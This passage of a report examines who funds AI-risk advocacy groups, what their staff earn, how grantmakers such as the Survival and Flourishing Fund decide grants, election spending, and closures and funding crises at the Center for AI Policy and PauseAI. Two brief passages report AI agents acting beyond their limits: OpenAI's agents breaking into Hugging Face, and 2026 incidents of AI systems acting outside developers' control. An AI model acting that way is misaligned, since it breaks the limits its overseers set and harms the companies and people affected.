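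Adding a third to the pay of PauseAI's communications director raises the midpoint of the range from $57,500 to about $77,000, still well below the $95,000 midpoint for the Future of Life Institute's communications associate. Country therefore explains only part of the gap. Adjusting for seniority would widen it, since PauseAI wanted someone to lead its communications and the institute wanted an assistant to its team.

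But the same gap exists between two groups that both want to stop the development of superintelligence. PauseAI offered the equivalent of about £39,000 to £52,000 for a policy director, preferably based in London. ControlAI's policy advisors in London, who are less senior, start at £55,000.

The most likely reason is that ControlAI has more money. Ten people in the middle of its pay range for London advisors would cost about $930,000 a year in salaries, while PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in total since 2023.

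ControlAI's pay also compares well with that of the policy groups. Its Washington advisors start at $90,000 with no required experience, while the Future of Life Institute's policy staff start at $85,000 and must already have worked with federal officials. The institute's range goes higher, so it may pay experienced people more. In London, ControlAI's press officers earn about as much as the institute's communications associates in the United States, where pay is usually higher.

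The new grassroots groups are harder to classify because preventing superintelligence is only one of their demands. They don't pay badly. The salary range for the executive director, $250,000 to $300,000, includes what the heads of Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Action Fund earned in 2024.

PauseAI US is the best example supporting the common belief. It is in the same country as the policy groups, and nobody there earned more than $100,000 in 2024, when the Action Fund paid its executive director almost three times that. But the Action Fund also spent nearly ten times as much in total, and its executive director's salary would have used up PauseAI US's entire budget.

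There are too few groups to fully separate the effect of a group's budget on pay from the effect of its demands. A group that asks for a pause may have a small budget because donors prefer to fund more moderate work. Its demands would then lower its staff's pay, even though other groups with the same demands and richer donors pay well.

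## Grant and donation records: who pays the salaries

As far as public records show, a few wealthy donors pay for most AI risk advocacy. Donations from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, are the easiest to trace, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which evaluates applications for him, publishes the grants it recommends. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, give far more to AI safety as a whole, but little of their disclosed giving went to advocacy groups. The AI company Anthropic gave $40 million to a political nonprofit before the 2026 elections. That is about twice what all direct lobbying on AI risk may have cost in 2025, though election money mostly buys advertising.

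### Tallinn's grants

Donors sometimes favor the less moderate groups. PauseAI received the largest grant to an advocacy group in the fund's 2026 round, with $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz. The total is about two and a half times what PauseAI had spent since it started in 2023. If an employee costs PauseAI about $75,000 a year with overheads, a guess based on its advertised salaries, the grant would pay for 20 people for a year.

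The table lists grants the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for groups that mainly lobby or campaign on AI risk. It includes the AI Policy Institute, which is known for its opinion polls, because the institute uses them to argue for regulation.

| Group | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $1,621,000 | $772,000 | None listed |
| AI Policy Institute | $142,000 | $1,635,000 | None listed |
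| Encode | $50,000 | $516,000 | None listed |
| Secure AI Project | None listed | $383,000 | None listed |
| Center for AI Policy | $288,000 | None listed | Closed |
| PauseAI, with its German chapter | None listed | None listed | $1,535,000 |
| Humans in Control | Not yet founded | Not yet founded | $23,000 |
| Total | $2,101,000 | $3,306,000 | $1,558,000 |
| Share of the main round | 10.6% | 9.5% | 2.4% |

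Advocacy groups' share of the money fell by about three-quarters in 2026, because the round grew from $34.9 million to $63.6 million while the amount they received halved. The drop is similar under a broader definition of advocacy. If the Center for AI Safety, the AI Futures Project, The Future Society, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and CeSIA are included, which all do some advocacy, the share fell from about 22 percent to 6 percent.

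ControlAI, PauseAI US and Americans for Responsible Innovation are important employers that do not appear in any of the three rounds, so other donors must be paying their staff. Some grants were also made outside the main rounds, such as another $300,000 that the AI Policy Institute received in 2024 from a committee that gives money without asking for applications.

### How ratings become grants

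The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its grantmaking method the S-Process, short for "simulation process". Twelve evaluators rated the applications in the 2025 round. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, each evaluator specified a marginal utility function for every application, a curve showing the value of one more dollar at each level of funding. The curve normally falls, because a group's first $100,000 may pay for its only lobbyist and its tenth $100,000 for something it could do without.

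An example with invented numbers shows how such curves can produce grants. Suppose an evaluator has $300,000 to divide between two groups she likes. She thinks the first dollar to group A is worth 10 points, falling steadily to zero at $500,000, and the first dollar to group B is worth 6 points, falling steadily to zero at $300,000. Each dollar should go to the group where it is worth more. The first $200,000 therefore goes to A, after which another dollar to either group is worth 6 points. The two groups split the remaining $100,000 equally, so A ends with $250,000 and B with $50,000.

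Tallinn similarly uses curves to rate the evaluators by how much he wants to defer to each. The evaluators discuss the applications and revise their curves during the round. The software also creates an artificial evaluator by averaging all their views. Tallinn can adjust the amounts at the end.

A group's grant is the sum of what the different evaluators would give it, so a few enthusiasts can secure a large grant even if everyone else is indifferent. In 2025, the evaluators worked in a main panel of six people and two panels of three, one that looked especially at freedom and one that looked especially at fairness. The freedom panel accounted for $504,000 of Encode's $516,000 grant, while the main panel gave it $12,000 and the fairness panel nothing. The freedom panel also accounted for 86 percent of Secure AI Project's grant. The fund changes its evaluators from round to round, and a group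 with so few supporters can lose them all at once.

Before the full round, an applicant normally needs a "speculation grant" from someone whom Tallinn or an adviser to the fund has chosen. Most groups receive this money within a month of approval, compared with six to eight months or longer for the full round, so it can pay salaries while the evaluators deliberate. The speculation grant can also exceed the final grant. Secure AI Project had already received $520,000 when the evaluators settled on $383,000, and it did not have to return the difference. Someone reading only the fund's summary list would underestimate the group's income by $137,000.

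Some grants come as matching pledges, which the recipient can collect only by raising money elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund evaluates applicants more favorably if they accept a pledge. None of the four advocacy groups in the table's 2025 column had a matching pledge, but all of MIRI's grant beyond its $215,000 speculation grant was one.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also repeatedly given more than it forecast. According to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, every round from late 2022 to 2024 exceeded its estimate, as did the rounds of 2025 and 2026. The fund gave $2 million in 2019, $19.9 million in the main round of 2024 and $63.6 million in 2026. The 2026 total was more than twice the top of the forecast range, $28 million. An advocacy group planning its budget can reasonably treat the forecasts as conservative about the fund's total giving, but it can't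 infer that its own chances of a grant are better.

### Whether the fund restricted advocacy in 2026

The fund's pages describe a new check that may have stopped some advocacy grants in 2026. A commenter on an online forum said the fund restricted advocacy grants that year, but the pages do not show a general restriction.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's application rules for 2026 did not exclude advocacy. In separate rounds, the fund invited applications for policy advocacy on climate change and legislative advocacy on animal welfare. Neither round was about AI, but the invitations suggest that the fund did not consider lobbying too risky in principle. It later recommended about $1.5 million for PauseAI, which campaigns openly and organizes protests.

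Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the grant process, takes responsibility for the effects of grants it handles and can refuse to handle one, most likely when it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefits. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) describes how the company asked outside organizations that year to review 30 to 35 proposed grants and give a positive or negative opinion on each. The panel could not block a grant, but the company had at first told evaluators that the panel would vote and could veto proposals. The company's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, later called this a miscommunication, and it could easily have started a rumor about restrictions.

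The company has not published which grants the panel reviewed or how many it then refused, so there is no way to tell why the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Secure AI Project and the AI Policy Institute are missing from the 2026 list. The company may have objected to them, they may not have applied, or the new evaluators may have liked them less. But all four were among the best-funded advocacy groups of 2025, and they dropped off the list in the first year of the new check, so caution about lobbying plausibly contributed.

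The panel also has a conflict of interest. The company wanted reviewers active in the same area as the proposed grants, so a reviewer may be judging a competitor. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation were all on the panel and received grants in the same round. Five other members are anonymous, and applicants cannot find out what any reviewer said about them.

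The check may matter more in future. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects the company to consult the panel more often and refuse more AI-related grants if AI causes more disruption. Advocates would also most want to expand under those conditions.

### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute employs its own lobbyists and also funds other groups. Most of its wealth comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave it tokens valued at about $665 million in 2021. The institute has done little fundraising since, and its money does not depend on the success of any AI company.

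The Future of Life Institute's 2026 grant to PauseAI US was $200,000, which would have paid the group's three salaries of late 2024 for about nine months. The institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) gives the grant's purpose as public awareness and community engagement around the message "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe." That purpose fits an organizing or communications job better than a lobbying one.

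The institute has also given Encode a fairly large grant. This was unusual, because the institute does not normally fund outside 501(c)(4) groups.

### Coefficient Giving, Longview and other large funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, distributes most of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving. It is by far the largest funder of AI safety, but its only large public grant to a lobbying group went to Americans for Responsible Innovation. It finds most recipients through its own research, so a new advocacy group usually cannot just apply for a grant.

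Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, advises rich donors on where to give. It has no public grants to lobbying groups with 501(c)(4) status, but it does not publish most of the grants it arranges, so it may well be paying for lobbyists whom outsiders cannot trace to it.

A summer 2026 digest of AI safety funders gives an idea of the sums involved. Many of its figures are estimates, and it counts some money twice when one funder gives through another.

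| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
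| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million |

These rows add up to about $540 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. The forecast for Tallinn's fund was less than half of what the fund eventually recommended, and the forecast for Longview doubles the amount it moved in the first half of the year. The 2025 amount for Coefficient Giving includes only public grants.

Most of this money will go to research. Schmidt Sciences mainly supports academics, and the OpenAI Foundation's work on AI covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects on young people. The much smaller Long-Term Future Fund seems never to have supported a 501(c)(4) lobbying group. It is now closing and has passed nearly all its applications to Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses a version of the S-Process and whose donors include both Tallinn and Moskovitz. Lightcone Commons plans a round about every three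 months. This would help small groups that cannot wait most of a year for an answer, but the money would still come from the same donors.

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world decide where AI safety grants go, and that they will soon direct more than $1 billion a year. That would average roughly $17 million to $33 million each. If a handful of them lose interest in a group, it can be hard for the group to find other funders.

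### Small donors

No one has published a total for small gifts to advocacy groups. The nearest thing to a public record is Manifund, the website where PauseAI Australia applied for money. In 2025, Manifund made 234 grants to all kinds of AI safety projects, totaling $6 million, or about $26,000 each on average. A grant of that size would pay for a part-time organizer at PauseAI's rates, or a lobbyist in Washington for about two months.

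Small donors matter more to lobbying groups than these sums suggest, because many larger sources of money are closed to such groups. In an essay on the closure of the Center for AI Policy, a former employee estimates that foundations, corporate matching programs and similar channels make up 38 percent of US giving and often cannot support a 501(c)(4) at all. Individuals can give to one, but they don't get a tax deduction.

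A group can also use small gifts to show that it has public support. When Secure AI Project was raising money for 2026 and 2027, for example, it especially wanted new individual donors, whatever amount they gave. But few small donors have the time and political knowledge to check a lobbying group's work, much of which is confidential. The former employee offered to connect anyone considering a gift of $100,000 or more with an adviser. For everyone else, including himself, he could only suggest an informal group that shares recommendations.

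### The estimate of $20 million a year

The same essay has the only published estimate of what direct advocacy on AI safety costs, leaving out grassroots lobbying. The calculation goes like this:

1. In the public lists of AI safety grants, less than 2 percent of the money goes to direct advocacy.
2. The true share is almost certainly higher, because the lists omit individual donors and many grants. Some funders even say that political advocacy is the sort of grant they might not report.
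3. Allowing for this, the author is 90 percent confident that the share is between 1 and 15 percent. Someone familiar with the funders put it at 1 to 10 percent, with 2.5 percent as the best guess.
4. Total spending on AI safety is somewhere between $400 million and $2 billion a year, with a best guess of $800 million.
5. 2.5 percent of $800 million is $20 million.

The estimate is very uncertain and is not based on a full review of the grant lists. If total spending is $800 million, a 1 percent share is $8 million and a 15 percent share is $120 million. The lowest share of the lowest total is $4 million, and the highest share of the highest total is $300 million.

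Tax returns suggest that $20 million is at least the right order of magnitude. Judging by their payrolls, Americans for Responsible Innovation spent about $2.6 million in 2024 and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund about $2.4 million. Eight groups of that size would spend $20 million. About eight groups were lobbying in 2025, counting the Future of Life Institute's policy team and ControlAI, but several were smaller, so the true figure could be somewhat lower unless the field grew quickly after 2024.

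At a full cost of $150,000 to $200,000 per employee, $20 million would pay for 100 to 133 people. This is slightly more than the 80 to 100 advocates estimated earlier from headcounts, even though the headcount estimate also includes organizers. Part of the gap is probably money spent on outside firms. Americans for Responsible Innovation spent roughly 18 percent of its 2024 budget on two lobbying firms, and the Action Fund spent about 41 percent of its budget on outside lobbyists and lawyers. If a fifth of the $20 million went to such firms, the rest would pay for 80 to 107 people.

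The 2.5 percent figure was a guess about 2025, and advocacy's share has since fallen steeply in the one large fund with full public records. Applying that percentage to the $1.8 billion expected in 2026 would give $45 million and more than 200 jobs, which may be too high.

### Election money

Far more money went into the 2026 elections than into lobbying. AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million. Gage attributes $44.4 million of this to groups that want AI regulated and $27.9 million to groups close to the technology industry.

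Anthropic gave its $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the Public First network. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers also gave to the network's super PACs. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street funded an allied group, Dream NYC. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Public First gave another $3 million the month before the election to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, the California legislator behind SB 1047. Wiener won a seat in Congress.

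Other money came from individual donors. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on elections by mid-October. The super PACs had spent $44.4 million by early November. The larger figure very likely includes individuals' gifts to candidates. One donor, the cryptocurrency investor Jacob Eliosoff, told Curi he gave because he feared that industry money would make politicians afraid to speak about AI.

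Guardrails Alliance had raised $11.7 million from technology workers, teachers' unions and others, but extinction risk is not its main concern.

Hardly any of the $72.3 million can have been payroll. The figure consists of what the Federal Election Commission calls independent expenditures, which is money spent to support or oppose a candidate without coordinating with a campaign. Most of that is advertising and mail. A super PAC normally reports its permanent staff's salaries separately, as operating expenses, which the published totals exclude. Public First Action itself is a nonprofit, so its 2026 tax return will list the pay of its best-paid employees, but the return may not be public until late 2027.

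So nobody outside the network knows how many people the $40 million employs. If 5 percent of it paid for staff, that would be $2 million, or 10 to 13 people at the costs used above. The 5 percent is invented but reasonable for a political group. A lobbying group with $40 million could employ at least 200 people for a year.

The election money may still lead to more permanent jobs. The networks on both sides have said they will continue, and Public First's Brad Carson told reporters after the vote, "We showed our might." New members of Congress who won with the network's help will also need advisers on bills.

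### How much depends on AI company shares

The next large increase in funding is likely to come from people who own shares in AI companies. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, said in September 2026 that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) points out that the projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public.

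Only a small part of the $40 billion would go to advocacy. But even if just 1 percent went to AI safety, and 2.5 percent of that to direct advocacy, the resulting $10 million a year would increase the $20 million estimate by half.

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the shares sold for $83 each and rose 17 percent on the first day. They fell below $83 within a week but were about 45 percent above it by December 4, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). A pledge of 100,000 shares to charity would have been worth less than $8.3 million at the low point and about $12 million in early December. A group should not rely on such a pledge to hire people until it has the cash.

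The money may also take a while to arrive. After a listing, employees and early investors usually have to wait up to six months before they can sell their shares. If Anthropic followed this practice, many of its staff could not make large donations until spring 2027.

Some of the funding already depends on these companies. The OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million is about 14 percent of the $1.8 billion for 2026, and its wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the nonprofit now called Macroscopic took part. All four were rich before Anthropic existed, so it is hard to say how much of their giving would stop if its shares collapsed. The Future of Life Institute is the main exception among the large funders of advocacy, but its wealth comes from cryptocurrency, which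 is also unstable.

Stan considers this dependence a problem for independent scrutiny of AI. One of her examples is Redwood Research, which received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI asked Redwood to help investigate a break-in at another company, Hugging Face, by OpenAI's own AI agents. If funding for this work rises and falls with the value of AI companies, a crash would hurt both the companies and their watchdogs. An advocacy group that won a long halt to AI development would also probably destroy much of its donors' wealth.

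### Whether the money compromises advocates

One reader of the essay on the Center for AI Policy suspected that funders avoid groups that pressure AI companies because the funders profit when those companies do well. He named Moskovitz and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who is married to Anthropic's president. In the discussion that followed, he said he did not doubt their sincerity. He argued that wealthy people tend to hire staff who honestly share their outlook, as newspaper owners do, and that this can affect which groups get money without anyone giving an order.

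The essayist doubted that profit plays much of a role. He thought some funders have more faith in the companies and so consider it too early to lobby for rules the companies oppose. Another reader pointed out that Tallinn's fund had supported the Center for AI Policy. The first reader replied that this did not explain why almost no other large funder had.

The 2026 grants are evidence against the simplest version of the charge. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic, and both then funded PauseAI, which wants to stop Anthropic's main business. But $1.5 million is a small sum for either of them. The subtler version is about which groups get the most money, and there the critics have a better case. Anthropic's own $40 million went to a network that wants binding rules for leading AI developers, under which Anthropic could continue to operate.

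Opponents of regulation instead say that Anthropic and the groups around it frighten the public to get rules that suit large companies. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." The investors behind Leading the Future, the largest super PAC against strict AI rules, also believe that regulation protects established companies. Curi reported that by the fall of 2026, allies of President Trump had begun a new campaign against Anthropic and safety advocates connected with effective altruism.

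The donors pay for persuasion, such as polls, advertisements and petitions, and also for journalism. Tallinn's fund recommended $807,000 in 2026 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes *Transformer*, one of the main sources on AI election spending. *Transformer* has criticized Public First Action for hiding its donors, so the money has not made it uncritical, but readers should know about the connection.

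The claim that this money created the public's concern is much weaker. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters rated AI and data centers as at least a major influence on their choice. Voters in ten states also went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers. Super PACs that spent their money on candidates are unlikely to have caused that. Hashim and Irwin give a simpler explanation for the demand for regulation: a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI systems acted outside their developers' control. Leading the Future started with more than $100 million but lost every competitive general election race it entered, so money alone evidently could not move voters the other way.

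The votes on data centers are weak evidence that people worry about extinction, since people can oppose a data center because of noise or electricity bills. The election results also don't prove that the safety groups' message worked. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most of the Republicans Public First supported lost.

An advocacy group can reduce the force of both charges by naming its donors and having several that do not depend on the same companies. The second is difficult at present. Carson, who speaks for the Public First network, was also the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2024. Congressional staff could assume that Anthropic pays the salary of an employee there, even if she truthfully says it does not.

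## Closures, funding gaps and job security in individual groups

Jobs at the smaller AI risk advocacy groups often depend on one or two grants a year, and staff may have only a few weeks' warning when a grant does not come. The Center for AI Policy reached its full size in January 2025 and had almost no money left by May. PauseAI US and PauseAI have each come within a few months of running out of money, but neither closed.

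### The Center for AI Policy, 2023 to 2025

The Center for AI Policy started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had any political experience. It made its first few professional hires that winter, and much of the original team quit soon afterwards. For most of its first year it had at most five full-time employees. Green-Lowe joined to work on legislation but also ended up recruiting and managing the team. Until October 2024 he wrote every funding application.

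By January 2025 the center had ten staff. The three in government relations each had at least a decade of experience on Capitol Hill, and two of them had worked for members of Congress from opposite parties. The others worked on policy, communications, organizing and operations. In almost two years, with an average of about six full-time equivalents, the center held 20 events and 406 meetings with congressional staff.

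The center raised money easily in 2024, when several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that recruiting one employee took 80 hours of work, while raising the money for that person's annual salary took about one hour. He based the size of the team on what donors then seemed willing to give, but in 2025 the center's funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and the Long-Term Future Fund were among the funders that gave nothing. Green-Lowe said that none of them had a specific criticism to share, though some had heard from others that the center was not a good use of money.

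In May 2025 he published an appeal, warning that the center would have to shut down if it did not get more money within 30 days. It had about $150,000 and spent $133,000 a month, more than 90 percent of it on salaries and health insurance. At that rate the money would have lasted about five weeks, but the center also had to pay staff for unused vacation and pay someone to close the organization properly, so it could employ the team only until the end of the month.

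The appeal lists five possible sources of money, and none was likely to pay in time.

| Possible source | Obstacle | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Very competitive | Decision in June |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Planned to limit grants to 501(c)(4) groups | Payment in September or October |
| Siegel Foundation | Had not yet agreed to accept an application | End of 2025 at the earliest |
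| A private donor | Had pledged to a partner charity that was waiting for the IRS | Unknown |
| Manifund | Dozens of competing projects | Not stated |

Paying the team from June until a grant arrived in October would have cost about $530,000. The center's donation page accepted gifts of up to $10,000, so covering that cost would have taken about 53 gifts of the maximum size. Green-Lowe expected that even if all five funding sources were generous, they would barely cover the year's expenses and leave nothing for 2026.

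He had considered cutting staff but decided against it. Two lobbyists were already covering all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees, and they needed colleagues who could answer policy questions and show that the center represented part of the public. He could not cut pay much either. The center had offered lower salaries in 2024, and the applicants had "serious and obvious problems".

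This argument is only partly convincing, since the center had managed with half the staff for most of its first year. But by May it was too late for cuts to help much, because even at half the spending, $150,000 would have lasted only until about mid-July or early August, well short of October. A smaller team from the start of the year might have lasted long enough to reapply.

The center closed later in 2025. The immediate cause was lack of money, but former staff disagree about why funding stopped. Green-Lowe thought donors had misjudged the center. A former employee, writing after the closure, gave more weight to the center's own mistakes. He wrote that it had hired too quickly, which put people in jobs that did not suit them and left gaps in areas such as technical expertise. A restructuring only partly fixed this. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two members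 of the founding team left early. People who knew the funders had told him that these problems mattered more than any general reluctance to fund advocacy.

Both men had reason to defend the center, so their admissions of error are probably more reliable than their complaints about donors. A commenter on the appeal who works in government relations suggested that prominent donors may also have become nervous after press coverage, including in *Politico*, tied AI safety advocates to their funders. The commenter did not know whether this had affected the center.

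The speed of the early funding may also have been a warning sign. Donors who give six figures after half an hour have not learned much about a group, and they may stop funding it just as quickly when they hear something bad.

When the appeal came out, some staff were already looking for other jobs, with Green-Lowe's encouragement. The communications director, Marc Ross, had just resigned to write a book on globalization. One of the former employee's last tasks was to compile the center's internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a successor. He later planned to donate to Secure AI Project and help seed new groups. He did not say where his colleagues went. The lobbyists probably had the best prospects, because they had worked for Congress and trade associations. Ten people may have been about a tenth of everyone in AI risk advocacy at the time, so the remaining groups would have struggled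 to hire them all.

### PauseAI, 2024 to 2026

PauseAI had no paid staff until 2024, when it hired an organizing director. In September 2025, PauseAI (2025) announced a grant from the Future of Life Institute and advertised four posts: a policy director, leaders for the British and French chapters, and a community manager. It offered at least two of these on 12-month contracts. A 12-month contract that started that fall would end in fall 2026, when PauseAI expected to run out of money.

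The head of PauseAI's French chapter became chief executive in December. PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* also announced €21,000 (about $24,000) in matched donations from supporters, slightly less than one month of the smallest budget PauseAI later described.

In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, PauseAI told donors that its money would run out about four months later, in October 2026. The appeal describes three possible budgets.

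| Yearly budget | Per month | Posts it pays for | Other spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $25,000 | The existing executive team | Two training conferences a year, at their current size |
| About $1 million | $83,000 | Also an operations director, a policy director, a fundraising director and two regional organizers | Larger conferences, money for chapters, new chapters in Asia |
| About $3.5 million | $292,000 | Also three more regional organizers, senior public affairs staff in places such as Britain and the EU, a content team and a chief of staff | Paid campaigns, and about ten times as much for chapters |

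The smallest budget creates no new jobs. The middle one adds five, which would cost about $375,000 at $75,000 each, the rough cost of a PauseAI employee with overheads. That leaves more than $300,000 of the increase for conferences and chapters. Only the largest budget includes senior public affairs staff, so a full-time lobbying job at PauseAI depends on a budget nearly six times what the group spent in its first three years.

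PauseAI wanted the fundraising director so that it would no longer be one grant away from closing. This is sensible, but the Center for AI Policy hired a director of development in October 2024 and was nearly out of money seven months later. A group that waits for a crisis to hire a fundraiser does not leave that person enough time to find new donors.

A single hire can substantially shorten a small group's runway. PauseAI's appeal does not give a bank balance, but four months of runway at $25,000 a month implies about $100,000. Hiring one more person at $75,000 a year would have raised spending to $31,250 a month and shortened the runway to a little over three months.

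Soon after the appeal, Fournes told readers that PauseAI had just heard of a donation that should extend its runway by two months, or about $50,000 at the same rate. He was confident of raising enough in time. If he was wrong, PauseAI planned to go back to being run by volunteers, which would end most or all of its paid jobs. A volunteer from the Australian chapter said his group did not rely on the funding and would carry on regardless.

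PauseAI very probably did not have to use this plan. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round included about $1.5 million for it. How long that lasts depends on how many people PauseAI hires:

- At $25,000 a month, it lasts five years.
- At the middle budget, it lasts 18 months.
- At the highest budget, it lasts about five months.

This fund can take months to pay a recommended grant. With the extra donation, PauseAI could have continued until about December, so money may still have been tight at the end of the year. If it now hires up to the middle budget, it will need another large grant by about mid-2028.

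The British chapter had an earlier deadline. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the international office had paid all of the chapter's costs, about £100,000 a year. The office could keep doing so only until the end of June 2026, because chapters were becoming separate legal entities that raise their own money. That June, the chapter reported that it had raised about £5,000 from individuals, enough to cover 18 days of its costs.

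A British organizer's pay had thus depended on the international office, which relied heavily on a few large gifts. The French chapter is better protected because it has more than a hundred paying members, and PauseAI's leaders describe it as self-sustaining.

### PauseAI US and the dispute over tone

PauseAI US ran short of money two years before PauseAI did. In November 2024, it announced that it had received nothing in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, although it had earlier received several of the fund's faster speculation grants (PauseAI US, 2024). It had just hired its third employee and could pay its staff only until the end of the year.

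The organization asked for $150,000 to last until the middle of 2025, or $25,000 a month, the same as PauseAI's survival budget. One donor gave $90,000, which paid for the whole organization for more than three and a half months.

PauseAI US also entered a donation election, in which effective altruists voted on which groups should share a pot of money. Its director, Holly Elmore, recalled in a later appeal, *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, that she spent a great deal of time answering demanding questions and that the group ranked well but received none of the money. Some readers of the discussion gave separately, so she considered the effort worthwhile financially, but she no longer thought it worth trying to persuade effective altruists. This may save her time, but effective altruists are an important source of money for AI safety, and a group that gives up on them has to find donors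 elsewhere.

Elmore has also made enemies among people who might otherwise support her. She argues publicly that it is wrong to work for AI companies, defend them, or be friends with people who have a stake in them, and she often names individuals. She has defended this approach by arguing that the situation is an emergency, that polite criticism is too easy to ignore, and that public confrontation attracts donations and recruits.

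In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, one critic who works in AI safety objected to a long series of personal attacks by Elmore. He said that she had compared him to a supporter of slavery, repeatedly attacked him for going to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended, and attacked employees of Americans for Responsible Innovation. He said he had asked PauseAI and PauseAI US several times to take a stand against this, and both had refused.

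A PauseAI US employee defended Elmore, replying that the group's top priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional offices in their home districts. He agreed with her that people who join AI companies are doing something morally wrong, and he would extend this to the companies' sales and design staff. Another reader, who had read some of her posts and liked much of them, thought having someone in her role was probably good on balance.

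The movement's tone became a more sensitive issue in April 2026, after someone tried to firebomb OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's San Francisco home. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported that groups opposed to AI development were facing questions about it. PauseAI condemned the attack as morally wrong, and its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* describes a peaceful movement whose members are respectful and act in good faith.

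Later in 2026, PauseAI publicly broke with PauseAI US. PauseAI's chief executive emailed supporters that it no longer endorsed the US group's leadership. He wrote that PauseAI criticizes harmful actions but condemns attacks on people's character as incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. He also argued that such attacks drive away people the movement needs to win over. PauseAI still welcomed volunteers in the United States.

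Elmore's supporters replied that her judgments follow from her premises. They argued that if superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, knowingly helping to build it is a serious wrong, and someone has to say so. They also thought her bluntness made it easier for others to speak up. Several people who disliked her conduct still rejected PauseAI's reasoning. They considered it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as a kind of violence, and argued that people need to discuss whether AI company leaders are trustworthy. One of them thought the real problem was that some of her accusations were wrong.

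PauseAI's rule is less restrictive than these critics feared. For example, it would allow the letter to Demis Hassabis that accused Google DeepMind of breaking specific commitments. But the objection about accuracy is good, because an unfair accusation does harm whether it concerns someone's actions or their character.

The dispute threatens salaries because donors can stop funding a whole organization over one person's posts. The critic wrote that he would never give PauseAI US a dollar while Elmore was associated with it. He also would not give to PauseAI as long as it kept the same name and did not fully describe the two groups' early ties. An organizer in Germany could therefore lose funding over posts by someone at a separate organization in another country. The critic thought some of Elmore's colleagues were decent people caught in a bad situation.

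PauseAI US's operations cost $25,000 a month, so losing a donor who gave as much as the one in 2024 would remove more than three months of funding. One commenter on the break thought the group might close for lack of money. However, the group was still expanding its work in fall 2026 and had a grant from the Future of Life Institute that year.

Elmore's approach also brings in some money. The reader who liked her posts was considering a gift to PauseAI US partly because of her stance on Anthropic, since he wanted to support groups that Anthropic's newly rich employees were unlikely to fund. No figures show whether she brings in more money than she drives away.

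It is also unclear how the break affected PauseAI's own finances. According to one commenter, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had earlier refused to fund PauseAI. The break may have helped PauseAI win its 2026 grant from the fund, but the order of events is uncertain.

### Groups that have avoided a crisis

Humans in Control was still fundraising in August 2026 and is too new to show much about job security. Its $23,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that year would not pay one full-time organizer for long.

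ControlAI, which started in the same year as PauseAI and the Center for AI Policy, has grown much more steadily. Money is a large part of the difference. Fournes wrote that ControlAI's budget was about ten times PauseAI's. ControlAI's London advisors have permanent contracts.

Jobs at a steadily growing organization can still be insecure. Few of ControlAI's donors appear in public grant records, so outsiders cannot tell how many it has or how long its money would last if one stopped giving. The Center for AI Policy also looked healthy in 2024, when its main difficulty was finding people to hire.

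The Future of Life Institute is in a much stronger position because it has large reserves. Fournes put its 2024 spending at $17 million. Even if its $665 million cryptocurrency gift had sold for only half that amount, the money would have covered almost 20 years of spending at that rate. A single bad funding round will not close the institute, but its staff can still lose their jobs if its priorities change.

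### Why the jobs are insecure

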